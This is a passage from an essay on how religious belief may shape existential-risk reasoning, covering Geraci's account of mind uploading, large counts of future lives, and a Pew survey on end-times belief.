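A government might decline to spend much on saving eight lives, but saving 10²⁹ would justify almost any expense. If Geraci is right that the hope of living as software comes from Christianity, a religious idea could determine the policy even though every probability in the calculation came from science. Someone who rejects that hope can remove the simulated people from the calculation and keep the probability. They would still have to decide whether to count Sagan's 500 trillion people, a figure that assumes only ordinary humans living on Earth.

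Religion may also affect how the public hears such arguments. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, which Bleich and Star cite, 39% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. A researcher may arrive at a 5% chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, but many Americans who hear that figure will already have a story about the end of the world to fit it into.
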